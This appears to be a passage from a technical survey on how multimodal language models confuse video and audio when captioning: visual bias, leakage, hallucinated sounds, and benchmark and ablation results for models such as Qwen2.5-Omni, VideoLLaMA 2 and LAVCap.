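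It is harder to tell how much of the fall is due to interference from the picture. Treat fidelity as the share of sounds that the caption gets right, which is only roughly true. On aligned clips, suppose that the model gets a share $h$ right by using the soundtrack. It guesses the others from the picture, and a share $g$ of those guesses is right. On mismatched clips the guesses fail, and the model gets only a share $h'$ right from the soundtrack. The fall is then

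$$\left[h + (1-h)g\right] - h' = (1-h)g + (h - h')$$

The first term is the loss of lucky guesses, and the second is interference. If there were no interference, $h$ and $h'$ would both be 0.23, and $g$ would have to be $0.37/0.77$, or about 0.48. Guesses that are right about half the time would then explain the whole fall, which is plausible because most sounds in ordinary video have a visible source. If the model never guessed, the fall would be entirely interference. The drop from 60% to 23% therefore can't establish interference, but Selvakumar and colleagues have separate evidence of it, since blocking the picture inside the model improved its descriptions of mismatched sound.

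VideoLLaMA's caption for the original dog and chicken clip mentioned barking, growling and clucking, and scored 0.8 for audio. When the soundtrack was replaced with typing, the caption still named barking as the main sound and scored 0. The 0.8 is therefore no longer good evidence that the model used the soundtrack rather than guessing from the picture.

### The helicopter clip, claim by claim

The clip of a helicopter over a city, with a child and a baby on the soundtrack, is one of the few printed examples that combine a mismatched video with "describe what you hear". Qwen2.5-Omni's answer contains five separate claims:

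| Claim in the answer | In the sound reference? | In the picture? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| the sound of a helicopter, "clear and distinct" | no | the helicopter is visible | hallucination |
| the helicopter moves from left to right | not a sound | yes, if the direction is right | leakage |
| there are buildings in the background | not a sound | yes | leakage |
| a child is speaking | yes | no | correct |
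| some music is playing | no | no | hallucination, unless the reference left it out |

The answer also leaves out the baby, so it covers one of the two sounds in the reference.

The correct claim, that a child can be heard, is the most relevant evidence on whether the model discounts the soundtrack. If the model had rejected the soundtrack as a recording error, its answer shouldn't mention the child at all. But the answer calls the child "background noise" and puts the helicopter in the foreground, so it looks more like the model took the main sound from the picture and added a detail from the soundtrack.

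The scene is plausible, since a family could have filmed a distant helicopter from a balcony while the children made noise beside the camera. A person who heard no helicopter in that video could easily report hearing only the children. This single example was chosen to illustrate visual bias, so it shows what the error looks like but not how often it happens.

### The same grid with multiple-choice answers

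Chen and colleagues covered more of the possible cases in their benchmark, MMA-Bench, but used fixed options instead of captions. For each clip, they asked which class best describes the visual content and which best describes the sound.

They began with 20,371 clips from the evaluation part of AudioSet, a large collection of YouTube excerpts with sound labels. They removed vague categories and had Qwen2.5-Omni filter out clips in which the source of the sound was hidden or competed with other sounds. People then checked the rest by hand. This left 658 clips in 49 categories. For each one, Chen and colleagues also made a mismatched version with the sound of a different category, such as a church bell with a dog's bark. The accuracy scores, in percent, are:

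| Model | Picture question, aligned | Picture question, mismatched | Sound question, aligned | Sound question, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9 | 95.3 | 60.4 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96.7 | 91.9 | 57.2 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 92.9 | 83.7 | 57.4 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.7 | 58.7 | 46.6 | 25.2 |
| VideoLLaMA 2 | 56.4 | 36.1 | 36.1 | 18.5 |

Here the instruction is known, and the sound scores still drop sharply. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 35 points on the sound question and fewer than 3 on the picture question. Asking specifically about the sound didn't prevent the problem in these models, all from 2025 or earlier.

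The picture wasn't always the stronger influence, however. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a mismatched soundtrack lowered the score on the picture question by 18 points, nearly as much as the 21 points by which a mismatched picture lowered the score on the sound question. VideoLLaMA 2's score fell slightly more on the picture question than on the sound question. Testers who ask only about sound would miss this interference. Selvakumar and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign that an unrelated soundtrack disturbed Qwen2.5-Omni's descriptions of the picture. But they used a smaller version of the model and a lenient visual score, and a caption can still score well despite a small error that would make a multiple-choice answer wrong.

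Two things affect how far MMA-Bench's scores generalise. Every clip clearly shows the source of its sound, so models can guess the sound from the picture unusually easily when the two are aligned, which widens the gap between aligned and misaligned clips. Gemini 2.5 Pro also got only 60% on the aligned sound question, although it identified the visible source almost every time, so some of the difficulty may be in choosing the expected label for a sound rather than in hearing it.

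Chen and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on the same two questions, using 1,207 other clips, each paired with its own soundtrack and, separately, with ten unrelated ones. On mismatched clips, accuracy rose from 25.2% to 79.8% for the sound question and from 58.7% to 94.4% for the picture question. This suggests that the original model relied on the picture because it was trained on matching video, and that training on mismatched clips can reduce this reliance. It is less clear whether the improvement carries over to free descriptions. The trained model's METEOR score on AVHBench's captioning task was 15.6, compared with 15.5 before, though METEOR is a rough measure of whether a caption names the right sounds.

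### Describing the sound before answering

A single-modality instruction can also be the first step of a larger task. In *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say*, An, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models describe one input, such as the recording, and then answer a question with the original inputs still available. In the separate-run version, the model writes the description in one run and receives it in a second run, along with the question and the original inputs. In the single-response version, the model receives all the inputs, then writes the description under one heading and its answer under the next.

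The single-response version is closer to "describe what you hear", because the picture is present while the model writes about the sound. It also changed later answers more. An and colleagues used a test in which a text, an image and a recording compete, and measured which of the three the model's choice followed. To correct for options that a model tends to choose anyway, they divided the probability of choosing the option for input $m$ by its probability when the model sees only the list of options, $C$:

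$$\text{NMP}_m = \frac{P(m \mid I, A, T, C)}{P(m \mid C)}$$

$I$, $A$ and $T$ are the image, the audio and the text. They then rescaled the three values to add up to 100. These are the averages for two Qwen2.5-Omni models and two of Google's small Gemma 4 models:

| Description before the answer | Text | Image | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 19.5 | 56.9 | 23.5 |
| of the audio, single response | 19.9 | 38.2 | 41.9 |
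| of the image, single response | 18.5 | 51.9 | 29.6 |
| of the audio, separate run | 21.0 | 48.4 | 30.7 |
| of the image, separate run | 12.1 | 66.8 | 21.1 |

Without a description, the image had more than twice the influence of the audio. When the models first described the audio in the same response, its influence rose by 18 points, slightly above that of the image. Describing the image first also raised the audio's influence, by 6 points, so perhaps a third of the 18-point gain comes from writing any description first. The effect also varied between models. For the larger Gemma model, the audio's influence rose only from 17.4 to 22.8, while the text's rose from 21.3 to 36.0.

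Accuracy improved too, but less evenly. On OmniBench, which has multiple-choice questions about an image and a recording, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B went from 46.5% to 51.7% and the 3B model from 43.8% to 49.6%. Extra writing doesn't explain much of this, since a prompt that let the models reconsider their first answer brought gains of only 1.5 and 0.4 points. Qwen3-Omni improved much less, from 51.6% to 52.6%.

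Most of the 7B model's gain came from questions about speech, where its accuracy rose from 39.6% to 52.5%. On questions about sound events, it rose only from 51.0% to 51.7%. The main prompt may be partly responsible, because it calls for speech word for word but for other sounds only if they are relevant to the question. The 3B model gained 9 points on sound events, so the method does more than produce a transcript, but the evidence that it helps with sounds like sirens is weaker than it appears from the overall averages.

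Describing the audio helped more consistently than describing the image. In the separate-run version on OmniBench, a description of the audio raised the Qwen models' accuracy from 45.2% to between 45.7% and 46.9%, depending on its position in the prompt. A description of the image lowered accuracy to about 40% or 41%. When An and colleagues supplied the correct description of the audio instead of the model's own, accuracy rose to 53% or 54%. The models could evidently use a good description of the audio, but their own descriptions produced less than a fifth of the gain that correct ones did.

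An and colleagues interpret their results to mean that the model has the information but uses text more readily than sound when it writes an answer. If so, the order of a joint caption could matter. Both of VideoLLaMA's captions for the dog and chicken clip describe the picture first, so the model's own text already mentions a dog before it describes the sound. A tester could ask for the sound first and the picture second, then compare audio fidelity on the same mismatched clips. Reversing the order wouldn't help with every clip. Qwen2.5-Omni's description of the helicopter's "clear and distinct" sound was wrong even when the model had only sound to describe, so any later answer based on that description would start from the same mistake.

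## When a caption draws on the input it was told to ignore

Qwen2.5-Omni's answer about the helicopter clip drew on the picture in two ways. It mentioned buildings, which is open leakage that anyone can spot by reading the answer. It also guessed from the picture that there was helicopter noise and reported the noise as if it had heard it. This is a hidden substitution, and only someone who knows the soundtrack can tell that it is wrong.

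*Don't Let the Video Speak* gives a clear example of each kind of leakage, using clips whose picture and soundtrack don't match. The models were told to "describe what you hear". In one clip, the picture shows cows on a hillside and the soundtrack has a man speaking and birds chirping. VideoLLaMA 2 and three retrained versions of it wrote about "leading cows up a hill", which is open leakage. In the other clip, the picture shows frogs and the soundtrack has a woman speaking and a cat meowing. The same four models reported a frog croaking.

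Nishimura, Nakada and Kondo (2024), in *On the Audio Hallucinations in Large Audio-Video Language Models*, asked models about the sound in videos and collected 1,000 sentences from the answers. They labelled 332 as hallucinated, meaning that the sentences described sound based only on the picture. *Exploring Audio Hallucination in Egocentric Video Understanding* (2026) found that VideoLLaMA 2 reported the sound of digging in a first-person clip where digging tools were visible, and reported the same sound when it received no audio.

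Three possible answers about the street scene, where the only sound is a siren, show why a tester has to look for both mistakes:

| Answer to "describe what you hear" | Reading the answer alone | Checking the soundtrack |
|---|---|---|
| "a siren wails" | no leakage | correct |
| "a siren wails as a blue car passes" | leakage | the sound is correct |
| "an engine hums and a dog barks" | no leakage | both sounds are wrong |

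A check for visual words would score a caption that mentions an engine and a dog higher than one that mentions a siren and a blue car, although only the siren is in the audio.

### One hundred clips without subtitles

*AVSCap* measured open leakage on 100 clips from its own benchmark, AVSCapBench. None of the clips had subtitles or other on-screen dialogue, because a model could read that text and quote a speaker without using the audio. Each model received the full clip with the instruction "Describe the audio content of this video" or "Describe the visual content of this video". Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked each caption against a list of rules.

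In a caption of the picture, the checker flags quoted speech, tags for sound effects, verbs such as "hear", and descriptions such as "loud bang". It allows "he is speaking" and "he shouts" because a viewer could see those actions. In a caption of the sound, it flags colours, clothing, positions, silent actions such as a smile, written text, brand names and the names of people. It allows generic sources such as "a car engine" or "a dog barking".

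One flagged phrase is enough for a caption to count as leaking. *AVSCap* repeated the test with an explicit ban, such as "and do not mention visual information". These are the shares of captions that leaked:

| Model | Sound in picture captions | The same, with a ban | Picture in sound captions | The same, with a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38% | 23% | 48% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 72% | 18% | 25% | 24% |
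| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 73% | 16% | 29% | 27% |
| ASID-Captioner-7B | 49% | 50% | 29% | 25% |
| AVoCaDO | 99% | 100% | 89% | 81% |
| AVSCap-7B | 4% | not reported | 7% | not reported |

*AVSCap* calls the sound in picture captions "audio leakage" and the picture in sound captions "visual leakage".

AVoCaDO's developers trained it to describe sights and sounds together, and it evidently kept doing so regardless of the instruction. AVSCap-7B's low leakage rates are probably due largely to its training data, which has a picture caption, a sound caption and a joint caption for every video. The rules for writing the sound captions were also meant to prevent hidden substitution, so "a sharp metallic slam" was preferred to "a car door closing" unless the source was clear from the sound alone. The leakage test can't show whether the model learned to follow this rule, because a door closing would count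 as a generic source rather than leakage.

The all-or-nothing count also penalises long captions. If every sentence had a 10% chance of leaking, a three-sentence caption would leak 27% of the time and a ten-sentence caption 65%. *AVSCap* doesn't report how many phrases the checker flagged per caption, so some of the differences between models may come from caption length.

The rule about names can also produce false alarms. It assumes that a model that names a person has recognised a face, but a speaker on the soundtrack may have said the name. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked all the captions, including its own. The 48% suggests that it wasn't lenient with its own captions, but a second checker would have been a useful safeguard.

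### What a ban changes

The ban cut Gemini's visual leakage from 48% to 11%, so about three quarters of that leakage seems to have come from how Gemini interpreted the request. That interpretation isn't unreasonable, since a person asked to describe a video's audio might well say that a man in a kitchen is talking about bread, and the plain instruction doesn't forbid mentioning the kitchen.

Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's audio leakage fell from 72% to 18%, but its visual leakage only fell from 25% to 24%, a difference of one caption. *AVSCap* reports dramatic reductions in both kinds of leakage for both Gemini and Qwen2.5-Omni, which is wrong for Qwen's visual leakage. Qwen2.5-Omni may treat some visual information as audio, and so not apply the ban to it. Or many of the flagged phrases may have been names from the soundtrack, which the ban wouldn't cover. A list of the flagged phrases would settle this,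 but the paper doesn't include one.

The specialised captioners' output barely changed under the ban, so the ranking of models depends on the prompt. ASID-Captioner put less sound into its picture captions than Qwen2.5-Omni-7B under the plain instruction (49% against 72%) but far more under the ban (50% against 18%). *AVSCap* notes this reversal and concludes that any separation of sound and picture in such captioners comes from their training data, not from following the instruction.

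Gemini and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B also swap ranks, which the paper doesn't mention. With the plain instruction, 25% of Qwen's sound captions included something from the picture, against 48% of Gemini's. With the ban, the figures were 24% for Qwen and 11% for Gemini. For sound in picture captions, Gemini did better with the plain instruction and Qwen did better with the ban, but the gap with the ban, 18% against 23%, could be chance with only 100 clips.

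*AVSCap* therefore warns readers to treat the test as a "prompt-dependent diagnostic of negative-constraint adherence", meaning that it measures how well a model obeys a ban under one wording. This warning should accompany any leakage rate, including the 4% and 7% for AVSCap-7B. The paper gives no result for that model with the ban.

A model can obey the ban by leaving out the blue car but keeping the engine noise it guessed from seeing the car. The leakage rate would then fall even though the model relied on the picture as much as before. *AVSCap* didn't check whether the sounds in these captions were real, so the drop from 48% to 11% is good evidence that Gemini can follow the instruction but no evidence that it stopped guessing.

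### Five misread questions in 3,426

In *Devils in Question Relay* (September 2026), Zhang and colleagues tested whether models mix up the modalities because they don't understand which one the user is asking about. They gave Qwen2.5-Omni-7B only the text of 3,426 AVHBench questions, each about either the sound or the picture, and told it to reply "audio", "video" or "ambiguous" without answering the question. The model named the right modality 99.85% of the time, making about five errors.

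With the clips included, the same model got roughly 620 of the 2,290 questions about sound wrong. Even if all five misread questions were among these, they would account for less than 1% of the errors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such errors aren't simply caused by misunderstanding the question, and for AVHBench that seems clearly right.

But the test was easy. A question such as "Is the dog making sound in the audio?" names the modality, so a program that searched for the word "audio" might do about as well. Recognising the requested modality was also the model's whole task. It could do that and still lose track of the modality while answering a question about a clip.

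The result is also consistent with the large effect of the ban in *AVSCap*. A model can correctly identify sound as what the user wants described without interpreting the request as a ban on describing the picture. This misunderstanding could explain a good deal of open leakage, but it can't explain a caption that reports a frog croaking when the audio has no croak, since no reading of "describe what you hear" calls for a sound that isn't there.

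### Overlap with the right reference and the wrong one

Zhang and colleagues also tested free captions, using 400 mismatched clips from *Don't Let the Video Speak*. A language model had picked plausible replacement soundtracks for that set, whereas Selvakumar and colleagues deliberately chose remote ones. A Gemini 2.5 model wrote separate references for sound and picture. For the sound reference, it received the recording and an existing caption of both modalities, so a visible object could have influenced the reference. The researchers checked a random tenth of the references by hand and found 95% of that sample accurate, both in content and in which modality they described.

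The two references for a mismatched clip describe unrelated things, so word overlap can measure leakage. Zhang and colleagues computed CIDEr twice for each set of captions, once against the references for the requested modality (target overlap, where higher is better) and once against the references for the other modality (distractor overlap, where lower is better). When the instruction for the frog clip is "describe what you hear", the target is the description of the woman and the cat, and the distractor is the description of the frogs.

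When VideoLLaMA 2 was asked to describe the sound, its captions apparently resembled descriptions of the picture (distractor overlap 20.2) more than descriptions of the soundtrack (target overlap 13.9).

The two figures aren't strictly comparable, though, because CIDEr's weight for each word depends on the set of references:

$$w = \log\frac{N}{n}$$

$N$ is the number of clips and $n$ is the number whose reference contains the word. Suppose "speaking" occurs in 200 of the 400 sound references but 20 of the 400 picture references. Its weight would be 0.7 with the sound references and 3.0 with the picture references, so the same word in the same caption would count more than four times as much with the picture references. The two sets of references may also differ in typical length, which would change CIDEr's length penalty.

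A fairer comparison keeps the references fixed and changes the instruction. The published scores allow this if, as seems likely, both instructions used the same 400 clips:

| Model | Picture references, asked for picture | Picture references, asked for sound | Sound references, asked for sound | Sound references, asked for picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 29.3 | 5.2 | 17.7 | 3.7 |
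| VideoLLaMA 2 | 32.9 | 20.2 | 13.9 | 5.4 |

VideoLLaMA 2's sound captions overlapped with the picture references 61% as much as its picture captions did. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the figure was 18%. Some overlap would occur even if a model ignored the picture, for example when both references mention a man, but that should affect the two models about equally. So VideoLLaMA 2 does draw heavily on the picture when captioning the sound, and this conclusion no longer depends on comparing 13.9 with 20.2.

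#### Why the distractor score misses the frog

Distractor overlap compares the caption with the description of the picture, so it detects open leakage well but hidden substitution poorly. If the picture reference is "two frogs sit on a wet rock", the caption "two frogs sit on a rock" would overlap with it heavily. "A frog is croaking" would share almost nothing with it, since the usual CIDEr software doesn't match "frog" with "frogs". The croaking caption would also have almost no target overlap, so its scores would look the same as those of any other wrong answer.

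*Don't Let the Video Speak* also includes the clips with their original soundtracks and a sound reference for each. A tester could therefore compare the caption with the reference for the video's original soundtrack, which for this clip might mention croaking. If the caption overlapped heavily with that reference and only slightly with the reference for the soundtrack actually played, that would be direct evidence of hidden substitution.

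#### A judge that subtracts leakage

Zhang and colleagues added a judge, GPT-4.1, that works from meaning instead of shared words. It reads both references and the caption, then gives a quality score $Q$ from 1 to 5 for how well the caption describes the target and a leakage score $L$ from 0 to 3. The final score is

$$G = \max(1,\ Q - L)$$

This judge might well detect the croaking frog, because the picture reference mentions frogs and the rubric includes "ambiguous distractor influence". But a substituted sound would usually put $Q$ at 1 already, and the final score can't go below 1, so the leakage wouldn't change it.

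The formula also favours vague captions. The rubric gives a quality score of 3 to captions that are "partially correct or overly generic", so "someone is talking" could get $3 - 0 = 3$. A caption that described the woman and the cat perfectly but added a lot about frogs might also get $5 - 2 = 3$.

For captions of the sound, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B averaged 3.12 and VideoLLaMA 2 averaged 2.93. These scores are surprisingly close, given that the models' distractor overlap differs by a factor of four. Qwen2.5-Omni may leak less but describe the real sound only slightly better, or it may make more substitutions, which word overlap misses. Separate averages for $Q$ and $L$ would help distinguish these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues publish only the combined score.

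They compared the judge, GPT-4.1, with people who saw pairs of captions and said which was better or that the two were comparable. GPT-4.1 agreed with the people on 89% of pairs for sound and 87% for the picture, nearly as often as people agreed with each other (93% and 90%). As in Selvakumar and colleagues' study, the people judged the captions against the references, not the clips.

All three scores also use only the first complete sentence of each caption. This keeps rambling answers from distorting CIDEr, but it hides any leakage in later sentences.

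### Training models to keep the two apart

To reduce the mistakes, *Don't Let the Video Speak* used preference optimisation, the same general training method that Tang and colleagues used for video-SALMONN 2. The training pairs came in two types, based on 5,000 clips.

In one type of training example, the model received a clip with a mismatched soundtrack and an instruction to describe the sound. Training made it prefer a correct description of the new soundtrack to a correct description of the picture. This directly penalises open leakage, where the model describes the picture instead of the sound.

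The other type kept the same caption, which described both picture and sound, but replaced the original soundtrack with an unrelated one. Training taught the model to assign the caption a lower probability with the unrelated soundtrack than with the original. A model that guesses sounds from the picture would assign about the same probability in both cases, so this type also works against hidden substitution.

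These are CIDEr scores for VideoLLaMA 2's captions of the sound:

| Training | Original soundtrack | Swapped soundtrack |
|---|---|---|
| none | 27.9 | 13.1 |
| ordinary training on the same kind of captions | 31.3 | 16.9 |
| preference training on the pairs | 43.6 | 30.6 |

Ordinary training brought only a small gain, so most of the improvement can't come from learning the style of the references. The untrained model's 13.1 is close to the 13.9 that Zhang and colleagues measured on the same kind of clips.

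The swapped scores, where guessing from the picture seldom helps, rose by 17.5 points, so the trained model describes more of the real sound. Zhang and colleagues' own remedy adjusts the model's internal states without training. It cut VideoLLaMA 2's distractor overlap from 20.2 to 12.8 but raised its target overlap only from 13.9 to 14.4, so the captions evidently drew less on the picture without describing much more of the sound.

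After the preference training, CIDEr for captions of the picture hardly changed, but METEOR fell slightly, by two to three points. In one example with a joint instruction, the trained model described crumpling plastic where the picture showed a packaged sandwich. It also still missed a brief clink of coins, so better separation of sound and picture didn't enable it to detect faint sounds.

### Single-modality demands among many others

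Real instructions often combine a demand about modality with several others. *OmniCap-IF* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark that tests this with 1,920 instructions for 480 videos. Each instruction contains about seven demands, or "constraints", on average. Of the 50 types of constraint, 15 concern format, 12 the picture, 12 the sound and 11 the two together. One instruction tells the model to describe a red car "based solely on the visuals", and another tells it to describe a sound clip but leave out all sounds made by humans.

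Programs check most of the format demands. For content, GPT-5-mini reads the caption and answers prepared questions about it, and the demand counts as satisfied if the answers are right. These are the percentages of satisfied demands:

| | Picture | Sound | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78.4 | 80.1 | 72.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2 | 77.5 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 58.1 | 59.9 | 49.3 |
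| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 47.7 | 47.5 | 34.9 |
| ASID-Captioner-7B | 39.5 | 32.7 | 23.6 |

Gemini was close to the human level on content, and most models did about as well on sound as on the picture. These results are compatible with the evidence of visual bias because the questions mainly test whether the requested information is present and correct. For example, one instruction asks for a magician's exact words in one field and a participant's actions in another. The questions about the first field check that it contains the right quotation, so a model that also described the magician's clothes there could still pass.

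The videos have their original soundtracks, and Wang and colleagues selected them for good alignment between picture and sound, so a sound guessed from the picture will usually be right. In one experiment, they compared models that received only the soundtrack with models that received the whole video, using demands that the soundtrack alone could satisfy. Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniCPM-o 4.5 did clearly better on sound when they also had the picture. Wang and colleagues interpret this as good use of visual cues. They may be right, since seeing a speaker's lips or the source of a noise can help in interpreting a recording, but hidden substitution would produce the same improvement on aligned clips.

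The benchmark gives some support to *AVSCap*'s finding that specialised captioners ignore instructions. ASID-Captioner satisfied 24.5% of all demands, about half of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's 49.2%. Much of the gap came from format, where ASID-Captioner scored 17.5% and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 63.0%, but the captioner was also behind on content. A model trained on captions can still follow instructions. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's score on sound rose from 47.5% to 64.7% after training on 54,000 examples with varied instructions.

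A strict format can also make models worse at following content instructions. On 1,200 samples, Wang and colleagues kept the content demands the same and made the format stricter, from plain text to tables to JSON. Five models satisfied fewer content demands at each step. Tests of leakage should therefore probably avoid complicated formats.

*AVSCap*'s checker treats any quotation in a picture caption as proof that the model listened to the soundtrack, but a model can also recall a line or make one up. In one of the benchmark's published error examples, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was asked to transcribe a man's stuttering speech in a jeep but wrote "I drink your milkshake", a famous line from a different film.

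### Seven captions out of 500

Leakage also matters in training data, because a model that learns from sound captions containing visual details will learn to guess such details. In *EvA*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model that receives only sound. They generated about 54,000 captions for it from several sources, including time-stamped sound labels made by people, a speech transcript and a description of the video frames. The description was meant to help identify ambiguous sounds, and the instructions forbade visual information in the final caption.

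To see how well this worked, Xie and colleagues had a language model read 500 randomly chosen captions and flag any with details that would require seeing the video. It flagged seven, or 1.4%. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.6% to 3%, or roughly 300 to 1,600 captions in the whole set.

Some of the seven may be false alarms. The flagged phrases include "small dog" and "indoor environment", but a high-pitched bark can suggest a small dog, and echoes can suggest a room. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this and call their estimate conservative.

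Xie and colleagues' audit is conservative only for open leakage, because the language model was given only the captions and its rules allowed "piano", "dog barking" and other sources that a listener could plausibly identify. In Zhang and colleagues' main example of a hallucination, a piano is visible, the soundtrack contains only speech, and the model reports piano music. A caption with that mistake would pass the audit. Xie and colleagues' human sound labels make such mistakes less likely than in a model's free caption, but the audit doesn't show how often they occur.

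An audit for hidden substitution has to check captions against the recording. Nishimura and colleagues tried to detect the hallucinated sentences among their 1,000 using models that judge how well a sentence fits a piece of audio. Without further training, these models reached an F1 score of 52.2%, not far above the 40.3% for random guessing. After training on labelled examples, they reached 87.9%. Such a detector could screen training captions or a model's answers without reference captions. But its training examples came from models of 2023 or early 2024, so a tester would first have to check it on newer models, whose wrong guesses are probably harder to tell from descriptions of real sounds.

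## Removing or corrupting one input

Input ablation means removing or corrupting one input, for example by replacing the video with black frames or the audio with silence, and measuring how the output changes. Removing the picture can test whether a model guessed a sound from it. Ablation tests how much the answer to a fixed request depends on the altered input, whereas a single-modality instruction tests what a model uses from an intact clip when asked about the sound.

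The two tests can give different results. If a dog barks in front of the camera, a model might identify the bark from the sound, then report the same bark in a muted copy of the clip because the dog's mouth is open. The caption stays the same even though the model used the sound when it was available.

### LAVCap with blank frames, silence and swapped inputs

In October 2025, Ishikawa and colleagues ran the most complete ablation of a captioner. They tested LAVCap, which Rho, Lee and colleagues (*LAVCap*, 2025) built from an audio encoder, an image encoder and the language model Llama 2. It receives 20 frames and the soundtrack of a ten-second clip. The prompt "Please describe the audio" worked best in Rho and colleagues' tests.

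Ishikawa and colleagues replaced one input at a time and scored the captions against the AudioCaps references. A CIDEr score of 0.805 on their scale equals 80.5 in the earlier sections.

| Change | CIDEr | Share of the original score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.805 | 100% |
| random-noise image | 0.697 | 87% |
| black frames | 0.685 | 85% |
| white frames | 0.674 | 84% |
| picture from another clip | 0.566 | 70% |
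| silence | 0.333 | 41% |
| random noise as sound | 0.226 | 28% |
| soundtrack from another clip | 0.140 | 17% |

Losing the sound hurt far more than losing the picture, which Ishikawa and colleagues call an audio bias.

They also infer from the similar scores for black, white and noise images that the model uses little fine visual detail, but this doesn't follow, because none of those images contains any. The relevant comparison is with the original frames, and scores are 13% to 16% lower without them. A picture from another clip lowered the score twice as much as a blank one, so LAVCap does respond to what the frames contain.

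### When the references mostly describe sound

These scores are largely what a good sound captioner should get, although the word "bias" suggests a fault. When the soundtrack came from another clip, LAVCap's caption was still scored against the reference for the original sound, which the model no longer received. A model that described the new soundtrack perfectly would score close to zero, while one that ignored the soundtrack and guessed every sound from the picture would keep its full score. The fall to 0.140 is therefore good evidence that LAVCap uses the audio.

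The score with silence is more worrying. LAVCap should report no sounds when given silence, yet it kept 41% of its score. Stock phrases that fit many clips will account for some of this, but they would also help captions generated with the wrong soundtrack, which scored less than half as much as those generated with silence, so LAVCap was probably inferring sounds from the picture.

The references also hide a captioner's use of the picture to describe what is visible. Suppose a captioner describes the street scene as "a woman walks a dog past a blue car while a siren wails", but writes only "a siren wails" when the frames are black. The second caption loses all the visual detail, yet it would score higher against a reference that mentions only the siren. A captioner that used both inputs equally would therefore appear biased toward audio.

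AudioCaps references aren't purely about sound, though. *LAVCap* describes them as based solely on audio, but Kim and colleagues let their workers consult the video as a last resort. *Clotho* (2019) argues that annotators who can see the video may describe what they see instead of what they hear, and the annotators for its own dataset received only the recording. Visual details in the AudioCaps references could therefore explain some of the loss in performance with blank frames.

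In Rho and colleagues' experiments, how much the picture seemed to help depended on how captions were scored. A version of LAVCap trained on sound alone scored 77.9 on CIDEr, compared with 83.1 for a version with both inputs and a training step that aligns them. By this measure the picture adds little. They also asked 20 people to rate 35 captions from 1 to 5 for how well they described the video. Captions from a sound-only model averaged 2.89, those from a picture-only model 2.71, and those from the full model 4.08. When captions were judged against the whole video, sound and picture seemed about equally useful, and leaving either out lowered the average rating by more than a point.

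### The rerun on AudioVisualCaps

Ishikawa and colleagues built a dataset, AudioVisualCaps, with reference captions that cover picture and sound together. They had BLIP-2, an image captioner, describe the video frames. For the test clips, the language model gpt-oss-20b merged each description with the AudioCaps caption, and people checked the result. For the training clips, the team saved money by joining the two captions with "and" instead.

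The original LAVCap, trained on AudioCaps, scored 0.204 against the new references. After training on the joined captions, it scored 0.665. When Ishikawa and colleagues instead trained the model on one of the two captions, chosen at random each time, it scored 0.392. The same information was available in both cases, so much of the improvement comes from learning that a caption should have two parts.

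They then repeated the ablations with the retrained model:

| Change | CIDEr | Share of the original score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.665 | 100% |
| random-noise image | 0.020 | 3% |
| black or white frames | 0.018 | 3% |
| picture from another clip | 0.049 | 7% |
| silence | 0.141 | 21% |
| random noise as sound | 0.136 | 20% |
| soundtrack from another clip | 0.137 | 21% |

Ishikawa and colleagues call these results symmetric because the model now gets worse whichever input they disturb, but its score with silence is almost eight times its score with black frames. By the reasoning they applied to AudioCaps, the model has gone from an audio bias to a visual one.

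Even that reading takes the 0.018 too literally. With black frames the model still had the complete soundtrack, and half of each reference describes sound. The original LAVCap, which describes mostly sound, scored 0.204 on the same references, more than ten times as much. METEOR shows the same pattern, with 0.055 for the retrained model given black frames and 0.138 for the original. Black frames evidently also stopped the retrained model from describing the sound. An image from the wrong clip lowered the score slightly less than a blank one did, whereas on AudioCaps it lowered the score more. Both results suggest that the blank image disrupted the model in addition to removing visual information.

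A rough sum makes the same point. If each input supplied its own half of the caption, the score with only sound and the score with only picture should add up to about the full score. On AudioCaps they add up to more:

$$0.685 + 0.333 = 1.018 > 0.805$$

This is what one would expect when the same sound can be either heard or guessed, though stock phrases count twice in the sum. On AudioVisualCaps they add up to far less:

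$$0.018 + 0.141 = 0.159 < 0.665$$

CIDEr's usual length penalty may explain part of the shortfall, since a 10-word caption scored against a 17-word reference loses about half its score. But the shortfall is large enough that the retrained model probably produces poor captions whenever either input differs from its training data.

The training captions and the references both differed between the experiments, so the comparison can't show which one changed the apparent bias. The older result from Kim and colleagues, where the picture-only captioner won on one dataset and lost on the other, has the same problem if they trained a separate captioner for each dataset. Ishikawa and colleagues could separate the two causes without more training by scoring the original LAVCap's ablated captions against the AudioVisualCaps references, and the retrained model's captions against the AudioCaps references.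 The second comparison would also show whether the retrained model still describes the sound when the frames are black.

### First-person video with and without its sound

*Exploring Audio Hallucination in Egocentric Video Understanding*, an April 2026 study by researchers at Meta and the University of Maryland, found almost the opposite of LAVCap's behaviour. It reports that models such as VideoLLaMA 2 gave nearly identical descriptions of the sound with and without the audio. Its evidence is the clip with the digging tools, where VideoLLaMA 2 reported digging both times. The model added a barking dog when it received the soundtrack, but the study also counts the bark as a hallucination. The study doesn't report how often descriptions stayed the same.

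The rates it does give come from a different test that kept the soundtrack. The researchers took 300 clips from Ego4D, a large collection of videos from head-mounted cameras, cut the audio into ten-second pieces, and had Qwen2.5-Omni caption each one. The language model LLaMA3-70B then compared these captions with people's written accounts of what the camera wearer was doing. It labelled a sound as foreground if it came from the wearer's actions, such as using a blender, and as background if nothing in the account explained it.

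From this material, LLaMA3-70B wrote questions about sounds in the clip and about plausible sounds that were absent. After a manual review, 1,000 questions remained. About half ask where a sound comes from and half want a yes or no. GPT-4o marked the answers. These are the percentages each model got right:

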